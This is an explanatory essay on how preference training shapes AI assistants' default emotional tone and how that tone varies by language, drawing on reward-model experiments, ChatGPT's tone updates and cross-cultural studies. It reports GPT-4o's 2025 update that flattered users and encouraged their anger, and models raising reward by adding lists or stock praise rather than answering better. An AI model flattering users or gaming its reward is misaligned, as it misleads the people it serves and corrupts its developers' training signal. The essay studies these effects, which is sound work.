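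The formula doesn't represent who is choosing. If 65% of choices favour one reply, every rater might lean slightly towards it, or most might love it while a minority strongly dislike it. Both cases give the same gap between the two replies' scores, because the model treats disagreement as chance variation around one shared set of scores.

The assistant then trains on these rewards. If it simply pursued the highest reward, it could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

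average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant answers message x with reply y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. KL, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average of ln[π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x)] over the assistant's replies. The penalty weight β sets how much this movement costs. The best possible assistant by this standard is:

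π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

The formula multiplies each reply's probability before this training by a factor that grows with its reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of the numerator over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Because the reward is divided by the penalty weight β, a small β magnifies small differences in reward. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, is derived from the same formula.

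### A worked case with two groups of raters

In an invented example, the user who has passed an exam after failing it twice can receive only the excited reply or the calm, warm one. Group A supplies 70% of the comparisons and chooses the excited reply 80% of the time. Group B supplies the other 30% and chooses the excited reply 30% of the time.

1. Pooled together, the raters choose the excited reply 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65% of the time.
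2. The reward gap in its favour is ln(0.65 ÷ 0.35) = 0.62.
3. Suppose the starting model gives each reply half the time and β is 0.1. The odds of the excited reply become exp(0.62 ÷ 0.1), or about 490 to 1.
4. The trained assistant therefore gives the excited reply about 99.8% of the time.

The result is so lopsided because the penalty is small compared with the reward. Moving from an even split to giving only the excited reply raises the average reward by 0.31, half the reward gap, and adds a penalty of at most 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.07. With a β of 1, the assistant would give the excited reply 65% of the time, matching the raters' split.

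If the developers trained a separate assistant on group B's choices alone, it would give the calm reply more than 99.9% of the time. Group B prefers calm less strongly than group A prefers excitement, but training would make the two defaults equally consistent.

The table shows what happens when only the mix of raters changes.

| Comparisons from group A | Pooled choices for the excited reply | Reward gap | Assistant gives the excited reply |
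|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 70% | 65% | 0.62 | 99.8% |

If a company recruited equal numbers of raters from both groups, its assistant would still be excited 88% of the time, because group A has the stronger preference. So a balanced rater pool doesn't guarantee a balanced default. The mix still matters a lot near the tipping point, where raising group A's share of comparisons from 30% to 50% turns a mostly calm assistant into a mostly excited one.

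This outcome has some justification. If users resemble the raters and the assistant can't tell the groups apart, the majority's favourite is the best guess for each user. Always giving the excited reply would match what people would choose 65% of the time, while mixing the two replies in a 65:35 ratio would match only about 55% of the time.

Only group B is worse off, because its members get the reply they would choose 30% of the time instead of 70%. Separate assistants would raise the overall figure to 77% without any loss to group A, so the loss comes from failing to distinguish between users who want different things.

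### Where practice departs from the formula

Both formulas include the prompt x, so they don't require one register for every user. If group A wrote in English and group B in Japanese, a reward model could learn to favour excited replies in one language and calm ones in the other. Pooling hides a difference between groups only when their prompts look alike. That is a real risk with a dataset like PRISM, which is almost entirely in English.

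The result also depends on which replies the starting model already favors. If it gave the excited reply only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to about 83%. If it started at 0.1%, training would raise that to about 33%. An assistant's manner can therefore depend as much on the web text and example replies it learned from earlier as on its raters.

Real assistants also have far more than two replies to choose from. A moderately cheerful reply might appeal to both groups, and if it won most of its comparisons against the other two, training would favour it. Pooling preferences can therefore make the default either the majority's favourite or a compromise that is nobody's ideal.

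Tone is also only one part of a reply, so if the calm reply is more accurate or useful, it may earn a higher reward overall even if raters dislike its tone. Reward models also make errors, and developers usually stop training before it reaches the theoretical optimum.

Finally, companies rarely rely on one reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules, and whether users like the reply. Employees choose how much weight each signal gets, and those choices shape the assistant. For all these reasons, the 99.8% in the worked case shows which way training pushes, but not how far it will move a real product.

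### Small preferences in real reward models

The best-known experiments on how training amplifies stylistic preferences concern formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) first looked for such preferences in existing data. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 18.5% of preferred replies contained an exclamation mark, compared with 15.8% of rejected ones, and 7.3% had an affirmative tone, compared with 6.5%. The paper concluded that humans and GPT-4, then widely used as an automated judge, both liked these features, and that GPT-4's preference for them was generally stronger.

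Length alone, rather than a preference for enthusiasm, could explain the human result. Preferred replies were about 20% longer, which gave them more room for exclamation marks, and the share containing one was about 17% higher. This explanation would also fit better with the slight preference for less human-like replies that other researchers found.

A second test avoided this problem for AI judges. The team took replies with a given feature, removed only that feature, and had each judge compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with exclamation marks 80.5% of the time, the one with emoji 87% and the one with an affirmative tone 89%. A developer who trained a model on GPT-4's verdicts could have passed these strong preferences on to it.

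Among six other judges, all openly available reward models that developers can use to score replies, the preference for exclamation marks ranged from 28.5% to 78%, and for emoji from 15% to 97%. Two companies could start with the same model and prompts, choose different reward models, and end up with noticeably different assistants. In those cases, the choice of reward model might matter more than any rater's nationality.

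The researchers then tested how much biased data it takes to create a preference. They trained a reward model on comparisons from which they had removed every reply containing a list, and it preferred lists 51% of the time, which is close to indifference. They then added pairs in which the reply with a list always won:

| Biased pairs added | Reward model's preference for lists |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
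| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 comparisons. A few prolific raters could make that many. But the added pairs were an unusually strong signal, because the two replies in each pair were otherwise identical, the same kind of reply always won, and the rest of the data contained no lists to counteract them. Real raters contradict one another and themselves, so a small group who prefer exclamation marks would probably have less influence than the added pairs did.

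Training an assistant with these reward models made the preferences more visible. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues began with a version of Llama 3 that already used a lot of lists and bold text. After DPO training it used more of both, even when the reward model was trained on the cleaned data. *Online* methods, in which the assistant keeps producing new replies for the reward model to score, amplified these habits further. One round of online training on 20,000 prompts had about as much effect as ordinary DPO on 60,000. A model can raise its score more easily by adding a list than by giving a better answer, and the same is presumably true of adding "Great question!"

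That last step is an inference. The training experiments used biased choices about lists and bold text, not about exclamation marks, emoji or emotional tone, and the models were small and are now well out of date. The experiments show that the amplification in the worked case can happen in practice, but not that it happened to any assistant's emotional register.

One partial remedy is to train the reward model to give two scores, one for quality and one for the unwanted feature, and then use only the quality score. This reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% with little loss of accuracy. By contrast, deleting every pair that contained lists or bold text removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse. The two-score method requires a feature that software can count, such as exclamation marks, so it could miss a reply that is breathless without them.

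### Replies that raters never see

A rater can choose only among the replies shown. If all four are versions of "That's AMAZING!", a rater who would have preferred a quiet congratulation can't choose one. They may pick the least excited version, or whichever gives the best advice, and their choice will look like a preference for excitement.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied this problem for values instead of tone in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Working in a local language, each person read 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four replies to each. One was a model's ordinary reply, and the researchers had selected the other three to express opposite values or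 a balance between them.

The values came from two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from *survival* values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to *self-expression* values, which emphasize individual autonomy. In all five countries, people's choices varied widely on both scales and averaged near the middle.

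The team gave the same prompts to 21 leading models. In English, every model's replies were almost exclusively secular and self-expressive. Only 41% of the people surveyed had preferences within the models' range. That figure counts everyone who scored at or above the lowest model scores on both scales, so it measures overlap in values, not satisfaction with the replies. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

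Similarity on this scale undermines the usual way of collecting preferences. Developers normally generate candidate replies independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. When the Meta team generated sets of four replies this way, on average only 15% of the sets included at least one traditional reply, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. More randomness didn't reliably help, since a model can vary its wording without varying the values it expresses.

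Their remedy is *negatively correlated sampling*, which means generating the candidates so that one reply of a given kind makes another of that kind less likely. To do this, they simply asked a single model to write all four replies at once and told it that the replies should "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival reply to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither kind.

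To test whether this affected training, the team used the prompts from PRISM and had an AI judge pick the reply that best expressed a particular value. Models trained on choices among ordinary candidates barely changed, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Their replies beat the original model's on the chosen value only about half the time. Models trained on negatively correlated candidates from just one model won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. The AI judge chose consistently, so training on real raters' choices would probably be less efficient.

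Recruiting raters from more countries will achieve little if they all choose among replies in the same register. A company that wanted to learn which tone people prefer would have to vary both the raters' tastes and the replies. It could ask a model for four replies with the same content, ranging from calm to excited, and show them to people in several countries.

The study doesn't show that candidate replies are as similar in arousal as they are in values. Models with similar values may differ in manner, since a secular reply can be excited or calm. The study also tested finished models, so it can't show which stage of training made their values so similar. But the project produced a dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and for 44% the raters explained their choice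 in their own words. Researchers could study tone by searching those explanations for complaints that a reply was cold or gushing.

### How often ChatGPT's tone has changed

The register an assistant learns in training can change from one version to the next. ChatGPT's has changed repeatedly, and the best-documented change was unintended.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage their anger. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. In terms of the formulas, OpenAI kept the same method but changed r, and the assistant's manner changed with it.

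Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and several worried about its tone, but the company released the update because automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. On the Sunday night after the release, OpenAI rewrote the model's *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

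The episode is good evidence that a change in reward can quickly alter how an assistant responds to people's feelings, although an assistant can flatter someone calmly, so flattery isn't the same as high arousal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also conceded the broader point about culture, that with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, "a single default can't capture every preference."

In August 2025, users had the opposite complaint, that the new GPT-5 was too cold, and OpenAI made it less formal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, the model would say things like "good question" and "great start" more often, and the company's tests found no increase in flattery. The new tone reached users worldwide within a day. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported that this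 change drew a backlash too.

More adjustments followed. The table combines OpenAI's own descriptions, mostly from its *Model Release Notes*, with an Axios report, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

| Date | Model | Change in default manner |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o | More flattering, withdrawn within days |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Warmer and less formal |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Warmer and more conversational |
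| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, through a new system prompt |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured and grounded |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and teasing offers to say more |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer gratuitous emoji |

These descriptions come without measurements, so it is unclear how large most of the changes were, and they depend on what the company means by words such as "warmer". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) illustrates the new style with replies to someone who had spilled coffee before a meeting and worried about looking like an idiot. GPT-5 began, "Oof, that's such a gut-punch feeling", and said it was sorry. GPT-5.1 began, "Hey — no, they didn't", offered to "coach" the user, and ended by describing the user's behaviour as resilience.

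OpenAI presents the second reply as warmer and more empathetic. It is more familiar and encouraging, but the first expresses more sympathy. Someone who expects comfort before advice might well rank the first higher. Cultures could differ on this kind of judgement, but OpenAI treats it as obvious in its announcement.

In another example from the same announcement, a stressed user asked for relaxation tips. GPT-5 opened with "Here are a few simple, effective ways to help ease stress", and GPT-5.1 opened with "I've got you, Ron — that's totally normal". The newer reply is more personal but no more excited, and both use emoji in their headings. So a series of "warmer" updates doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT has become more excitable.

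Companies can also maintain several conversational styles at once. In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high LMArena score that came from an experimental version Meta had optimized for conversation. That version was chattier and used far more emoji than the one people could download. The downloadable version later ranked much lower. This suggests Meta thought a lively manner would please the site's voters. It also shows that Meta chose the default most people received from alternatives it already had.

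None of these changes adapts the assistant to a particular culture. OpenAI hasn't said which countries the complaints about GPT-5 came from, and it generally announces changes in manner as applying to everyone. A user in Seoul who liked GPT-5's formal default lost it because other people, possibly on another continent, found it cold.

### What training changed inside Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. This comparison is better evidence than release notes, which describe what a company wanted.

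The researchers first asked the model to write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed these stories and averaged that activity for each emotion. From each average, they subtracted the average over all emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of one emotion, such as enthusiasm. They call this pattern an *emotion vector*. These vectors influence what the model writes, but the researchers stress that this doesn't imply the model feels anything.

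The team then gave the model neutral questions and emotionally charged prompts, and measured each pattern just before the reply began. They did this for both the base model, which had only been through pretraining, and the finished assistant. In the finished assistant, the patterns for brooding, reflective, vulnerable, gloomy and sad were more active, while those for playful, exuberant and enthusiastic were less active, as were those for spiteful and obstinate. The researchers summarize this as a shift towards lower valence and lower arousal.

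The replies changed accordingly. When a user called the assistant basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, then mentioned its limitations. The finished assistant said such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable".

This is direct evidence that training can change arousal, but the change contradicts the popular view that training makes assistants more and more excitable. Gloom is also different from the pleasant calm that many people want to feel, so someone who values calm might not want a gloomy assistant any more than an exuberant one.

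The shift was also similar on neutral and emotionally charged prompts. The changes on the two sets had a correlation of 0.90, although they were somewhat larger on the charged prompts. Training seems to have moved the assistant's whole emotional range in one direction instead of teaching it a different adjustment for each kind of situation. Much of the base model's pattern survived, with correlations between the base and finished models of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on charged ones. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the model inherits its emotion vectors from pretraining, and later training shapes how they activate.

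The study covered one model from one company, and Anthropic has since released several newer ones, so the result may not hold for other models. The team measured the model's internal activity before it replied, which is related to the reply's tone but doesn't measure how readers perceive it. The two sets of prompts differed in emotional content, not in the user's culture. The comparison covers everything that happened after pretraining, including any character training, so it can't show how much of the shift came from human raters.

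### Is "fixes" the right verb?

Developers can still change an emotional norm after training sets it. OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's manner at least seven times in just over a year, sometimes within days and sometimes by rewriting only the system prompt.

It could also mean that training settles on one norm for everyone, which has more support. Pooling the choices of people who disagree can produce a nearly uniform default, and experiments with lists and bold text show that training amplifies small preferences. Claude's emotional shift was similar across very different prompts, and ChatGPT's updates have mostly replaced one worldwide default with another. No experiment has yet trained copies of one model on choices about tone from different countries and then compared the emotional arousal of their replies.

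Training sets a default emotional style that may be much narrower than the range of tastes among the people whose choices shaped it, and the company can change that default at any time. Raters' norms therefore matter less than they might seem to, and more depends on how the company weights its rewards and whose complaints it acts on.

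## What models express across languages and national personas

Even if training gives a model a settled manner, that manner could vary with the language of the conversation. An assistant might congratulate people effusively in Hindi and drily in Russian because it learned the two languages from different writing. The argument's fifth premise is instead that the default register doesn't adapt to the user's language or country. Many studies compare what models express across languages and cultures, but most measured something other than the default register.

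### Four different tasks

Researchers have given models four tasks that are easy to confuse:

| Task | Example of what the model receives | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting feelings | "Your manager praises you in front of the whole team. How do you feel?" | How well the model knows people's reactions |
| Playing a national persona | "You are Mexican. How strongly would you express pride?" | The model's picture of a national group |
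| Answering a questionnaire | "How often would you ideally like to feel calm?" | The rating it gives when asked about ideals |
| Replying to a user unprompted | "I passed the exam I had failed twice." | The default register |

"Unprompted" here means that nobody has asked for a particular tone or role. A model could accurately describe how people in Osaka react to public praise and still answer them in the style of a Californian coach. It could also fail a test about Japanese norms but write Japanese that follows them, much as people follow display rules they couldn't explain.

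Personas and questionnaires are far easier to run than studies of real conversations, and could replace them if they gave the same results. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested personas by giving eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum. In one condition, the models read and answered each question in one of 12 other languages, and their answers were translated into English for scoring. In the other, they answered in English after being told to respond as a native speaker of that language.

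The persona replies contained more positive words and more language about helping and belonging, but GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated them less emotionally expressive, less formal and less attentive to other people's feelings. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated a smaller sample and found differences in the same direction. One question was about a boyfriend who answered every complaint with "I didn't mean to." GPT-5.5 suggested telling him, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack," when it wrote in Korean, but suggested demanding that he take responsibility when it wrote in English as a Korean speaker.

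A researcher who used personas to study the replies Korean users receive would therefore overestimate how positive those replies are and underestimate how expressive they are. For attention to feelings, the error was smaller in Japanese, Korean and Chinese than in several European languages, so using personas could create or hide differences between countries.

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, asked GPT-4 how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When the question was in English and began "You live in Japan", the model answered that it would feel nervous and anxious but determined. When the question was in Japanese, it answered that this would be fun, exciting and good for the friendship. The researchers judged the Japanese answer culturally inappropriate. However, the Japanese verb can also mean facing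 off in a contest, so the model may have answered as if the friends were playing a game.

Questionnaires have a different weakness, because a model's stated preferences depend on what it is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has "cooler people", either with no context or while preparing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In 76.7% of cases, a country's rank on a trait changed significantly between at least two of these settings. All five models favoured richer countries more when asked without context than they did on average.

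These choices were about countries, not feelings. But if a model treats Brazil differently in an essay and a video script, its rating of an ideal feeling is a poor guide to how it will talk to someone who has just passed an exam.

### How Claude's manner varies by language

The best direct evidence on unprompted replies comes from Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, released in July 2026. It covers 309,815 real conversations, which date from two weeks in May 2026 according to Tran (2026), in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*. The researchers worked in four steps:

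1. They grouped 3,307 values from an earlier study, such as encouragement and accuracy, into 339 broader ones.
2. They sampled conversations in which a user had given Claude a subjective task. The sample drew equally on three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination.
3. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in its own side of the conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.
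4. A statistical technique identified values that tend to appear together and arranged them along four axes.

One of these axes runs from warmth, including positive framing and encouragement, to rigour, including accuracy and transparency. After controlling for task, topic and users' values, the researchers found that this axis varied more between languages than any other axis. Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite, humorous and playful, and praised people's ideas more. It leaned furthest towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

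Taken literally, then, the fifth premise is false for Claude. English was one of the two languages in which Claude leaned least towards warmth, which also doesn't fit the suspicion that assistants export American cheerfulness. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and who could come away with different ideas of how good it is.

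But these differences between languages don't show that Claude adapts to local norms. Anthropic didn't choose them and doesn't know what causes them. It suggests that Claude may have learned each language's conversational norms, that training for a consistent character may work better in languages with more data, or that some languages may have more professional writing in their training text, which could carry different values. Only the first would be adaptation in a useful sense, and the study didn't survey users in any language about what they wanted.

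Some of the variation may come from the users. Sonnet 4.6 often mirrored people's tone and formality, and controlling for the values users expressed doesn't remove differences in how they wrote. If Hindi speakers write to Claude more playfully, Claude may be matching their tone. It would then be adapting to the person rather than the language, which many people would welcome.

The measure has limits too. Claude did the labelling, and it may detect politeness more readily in languages such as Hindi, whose pronouns and verb endings mark respect. The axis also treats warmth and rigour as opposites, although a reply can be both warm and rigorous. Claude could be equally friendly in English and Arabic but score as less warm in English because it corrects more mistakes there. The four axes together account for only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed.

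Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth, and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 towards rigour. If positions on this axis follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Sonnet conversation would be warmer than a randomly chosen Opus conversation about 58% of the time. Users still perceive the two models as having different characters, so people who have many conversations can notice small average differences.

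Above all, warmth can be high or low in arousal. Humour and playfulness are fairly lively, but politeness and affirmation can be calm, so Claude's warmth in Hindi might resemble either of the two warm replies to the exam news. No published study appears to have scored the arousal of one assistant's ordinary replies across many languages. Doing so would test the premise directly, and a company could do it on its own users' conversations with methods like Anthropic's.

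Won and Hu also had each model choose one of three broad courses of action for every problem, and the results offer some further evidence that language affects how models handle personal matters. In English, the models chose to confront the other person 34.1% of the time. In the other languages, this fell to 28.8%, while indirect approaches such as mediation or compromise rose from 52.0% to 57.6%. The persona replies were closer to the English pattern, with confrontation chosen 32.3% of the time. These differences are modest and concern advice rather than tone. The problems also came from an English-language forum, so they may not resemble what people elsewhere would ask.

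### Differences between models in one language

*REGARD*, from July 2026, shows that models can differ a lot even within a single language, whereas the argument's phrase "one default register" implies that all assistants share one. Its researchers asked 19 models in Russian what they thought of 500 people, places, events and institutions connected with the former Soviet Union. The prompt asked for a clear opinion but did not specify a tone, so the answers are fairly close to a default register.

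On a scale from 0 to 1, average arousal ranged from 0.34 for YandexGPT to 0.58 for GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. Average valence stayed between 0.61 and 0.76. Writing about the 1988 Spitak earthquake in Armenia, YandexGPT stressed the lessons for earthquake safety, while Google's Gemma 4 26B described a colossal catastrophe and wounds that have not healed.

The country where a model was developed didn't explain these differences. The Russian model YandexGPT was the calmest, but GigaChat and T-pro, also Russian, were among the most expressive. Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in the calm, middle and expressive groups. The best predictor was how often a model avoided the question with a stock answer, which YandexGPT did 55% of the time and GLM-4.7 about 1%. Across the 19 models, this rate correlated with arousal at −0.81. Even without the stock answers, the most expressive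 group scored 0.14 higher than the most evasive one.

So the intensity of the replies a Russian speaker gets may depend a good deal on which assistant they choose. The exact scores are less certain because the two AI judges agreed much less about arousal (a correlation of 0.46) than about valence (0.89), though they ranked the models in nearly the same order. Human raters also agreed only weakly with one another about arousal, which suggests that readers of the same language perceive intensity differently. The models differed less when asked for a description instead of an opinion. A model's opinions about monuments and politicians may also be a poor guide to how it responds to someone's personal news.

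*REGARD* covered only Russian, so it can't show whether any of these models changes its manner in another language. *AI in Mental Health* (2025), which compared eight models' replies to questions about depression, anxiety and stress, can't show this either. Optimism was the strongest positive emotion in the replies, with average scores from 0.592 for Copilot to 0.716 for Llama. Fear averaged 0.616, almost as high as optimism overall. But a reply about anxiety will mention fear whatever its tone, so automatic emotion scores can reflect the subject of a reply rather than its tone.

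### Questionnaires about ideal feelings

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (January 2026) gave Tsai's ideal-affect scale to GPT-4o and to ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. Each model answered 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. The prompt began with an instruction to imagine being a person, so the ratings aren't the model's description of itself.

ERNIE, the Chinese model, rated excited states higher than the American model GPT-4o did (4.65 versus 4.00 out of 5), which reverses the human pattern. ERNIE also rated calm states higher. When asked to describe their ideal state in their own words, the models differed more widely, with ERNIE using an average of 1.88 words for excited states per answer and GPT-4o using 0.06. When shown pairs of faces, ERNIE preferred the bigger smile 78% of the time and GPT-4o 60%.

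The result reversed when the researchers asked each company's image generator to draw a person succeeding at an important goal. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced 113 excited scenes and 2 calm ones, while Baidu's iRAG-1.0 produced 79 excited and 41 calm. This difference matches the human pattern. Different systems drew the pictures and answered the questions, so neither result can represent a company's "culture", but together they show how much the conclusion depends on the task.

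Models rated both excited and calm states higher when prompted in English than in Chinese (for calm, 4.93 against 4.72). The paper treats the calm result as a failure to reproduce human culture, because it predicted higher calm ratings in Chinese, as Tsai's 2006 studies would suggest. But in the much larger 2025 meta-analysis, European Americans valued both excitement and calm slightly more than East Asians did, the same direction as in the models' ratings.

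The balance between the two feelings also looks roughly human. Models rated excitement below calm by 0.41 points in English and 0.60 in Chinese. In the meta-analysis, the gap was 0.30 for European Americans and 0.39 for East Asians. The two sets of scores use different scales, so only the direction is comparable. Calm ratings in English were also close to the maximum of 5, which may have made the English gap look smaller. Still, these results are weaker evidence against cultural adaptation than the paper suggests.

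Its most striking result is that ERNIE, answering in English, gave calm states an average of 5.00 with no variation across 100 runs. The paper attributes this to preference training, suggesting that it has hidden any cultural tendencies behind a relentlessly positive "service persona". But the paper tested no model from before such training, so it can't rule out other explanations. The questions may have had an obvious answer, since few texts argue for feeling less peaceful. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after training also found that training made patterns for enthusiasm less active rather than more.

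The lack of variation is also less strange than it sounds. The paper contrasts it with the spread of answers in human samples, but 100 runs of one model are more like one person answering the same question 100 times than like 100 people. This also affects the paper's effect sizes, such as the gap between the two models' ratings of excited states, which looks very large (*d* = 1.85) partly because repeated answers from one model differ so little.

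### Playing a national persona

Models that adopt a national persona can reproduce a group's broad habits but get its distinctive ones wrong. *Expressing Social Emotions* (April 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, Phi 4, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 32B. Each model answered as European Americans, Mexicans and Chileans, rating how strongly it would express the emotions in the study by Salvador and colleagues. The researchers then compared these ratings with the human participants' answers in that study.

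All six models correctly had the Latin American personas express engaging emotions, such as friendliness and guilt, more strongly than disengaging ones, such as pride and anger. They did the same for the European American personas, although real European Americans leaned the other way. Five models also made the gap between friendliness and pride wider for European Americans than for Latin Americans, the reverse of the human result. The sixth, DeepSeek R1, showed no clear difference.

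This is surprising, because English-language training text contains a lot by and about Americans. A model trained to be a friendly assistant might attribute friendly feelings to anyone it imitates, and the paper suggests something similar. As with the questionnaire study, though, confirming this would require testing the same models as they were before that training.

The paper's table of emotions apparently swaps two entries, listing anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, whereas the paper's text and the original human study have them the other way round. If the researchers grouped the ratings as the table does, their results for unpleasant emotions are unreliable. They probably did not, because they applied the same analysis to the human ratings and reproduced all the original findings. The results for pleasant emotions are unaffected either way.

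The Mexican and Chilean personas answered in Spanish, as the human participants had. When the researchers switched them to English, all six models matched the human data more closely. The researchers infer that the models learned more about Latin American culture from English text than from Spanish. A simpler explanation may be that the models generally give higher ratings in English. In the main experiment, the American persona answered in English and the others in Spanish, so this tendency would have made Americans look more expressive. The study of GPT-4o and ERNIE found higher ratings in English than in Chinese. Using English throughout would remove the distortion even if the models had learned no more about Mexico from English text than from Spanish.

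When the researchers asked the models directly which of two groups would express an emotion more strongly, instead of collecting separate ratings, all six changed their answer on whether Latin Americans are more expressive overall. GPT-4o mini, Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi moved to the correct answer, while Qwen and Mistral, which had been right before, moved away from it. Qwen chose the Latin American persona only 2.4% of the time. A model whose answer reverses so easily has no stable ranking of the two groups that could guide an assistant's tone.

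Personas also understate how much people within a country differ. Real European Americans' ratings had a spread equivalent to 4.9 points of the six-point scale, but the models' ratings for that persona had a spread of only 2.8. Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model's word choices more random, did little to bring the ratings closer to the human ones. The models also resembled one another more than they resembled people, with an average correlation of 0.72 between models and 0.47 between models and humans.

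Earlier research found similar failures with political identities inside one country. According to USC Viterbi's *Not Feeling It* (2024), Zihao He and colleagues compared the emotional tone of text from 36 models with that of social media posts about COVID-19 and abortion. They introduced the term *affective alignment* for how closely the two match. The models often missed the emotional tone of the posts, and they kept a liberal slant even when told to write from a conservative viewpoint. The study did not examine national differences, but it shows that naming a group in a prompt doesn't reliably make a model express feeling the way that group does.

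### Predicting what people feel

Predicting people's feelings is less directly related to how an assistant expresses itself, but mistakes in prediction can affect its manner. An assistant that mistakes a user's embarrassment for amusement will probably answer in the wrong register, however well it knows the local rules. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a benchmark that tests this kind of prediction with 10,962 items in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. Each item describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and the model must choose which of 14 emotions a person in it would feel. White lanterns, for instance, suggest mourning in East Asia but may seem tranquil or festive elsewhere.

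At least five native speakers labelled each item, and the majority's choice became the correct answer for that language. The researchers then tested 17 models. To see whether a model leaned towards excited or calm feelings, they sorted the emotions into four quadrants:

| | High arousal | Low arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | amusement, happiness, surprise | awe, contentment, desire, relief, sympathy |
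| Unpleasant | anger, disgust, fear, pain | embarrassment, sadness |

They measured a model's bias towards each quadrant *q* as follows:

bias(*q*) = (items the model puts in *q* − items people put in *q*) ÷ all items × 100%

Suppose people put 200 of 1,000 items in the pleasant, high-arousal quadrant and a model puts 342 there. Its bias towards that quadrant is (342 − 200) ÷ 1,000, or 14.2%. GPT-4o's actual bias on the text-only items was also 14.2%. The biases for the four quadrants add up to zero, because every item that a model wrongly adds to one quadrant must be missing from another. A model with zero bias can still be inaccurate, because it could put the right number of items in each quadrant but choose the wrong ones.

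Models generally predicted high-arousal emotions too often and low-arousal ones too rarely, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards unpleasant, high-arousal emotions by 10.6%, while GPT-4o leaned towards pleasant ones. Most models had almost no bias in English. In Japanese, they predicted sadness and embarrassment too rarely on the text-only items, a shortfall equal to about 20% of all items. An assistant with this tendency could respond to a quietly ashamed Japanese user as if the person were angry or pleased.

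The models' apparent bias towards high-arousal emotions depends partly on how the researchers classified emotions. Someone who passes an exam after two failures might feel relief, which the researchers count as low arousal. A model that answers "happiness" instead adds to its high-arousal score, although the usual circumplex gives happiness only moderate arousal. Classifying desire and awe as low arousal is also questionable. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be a habit of choosing common emotion words over more specific ones.

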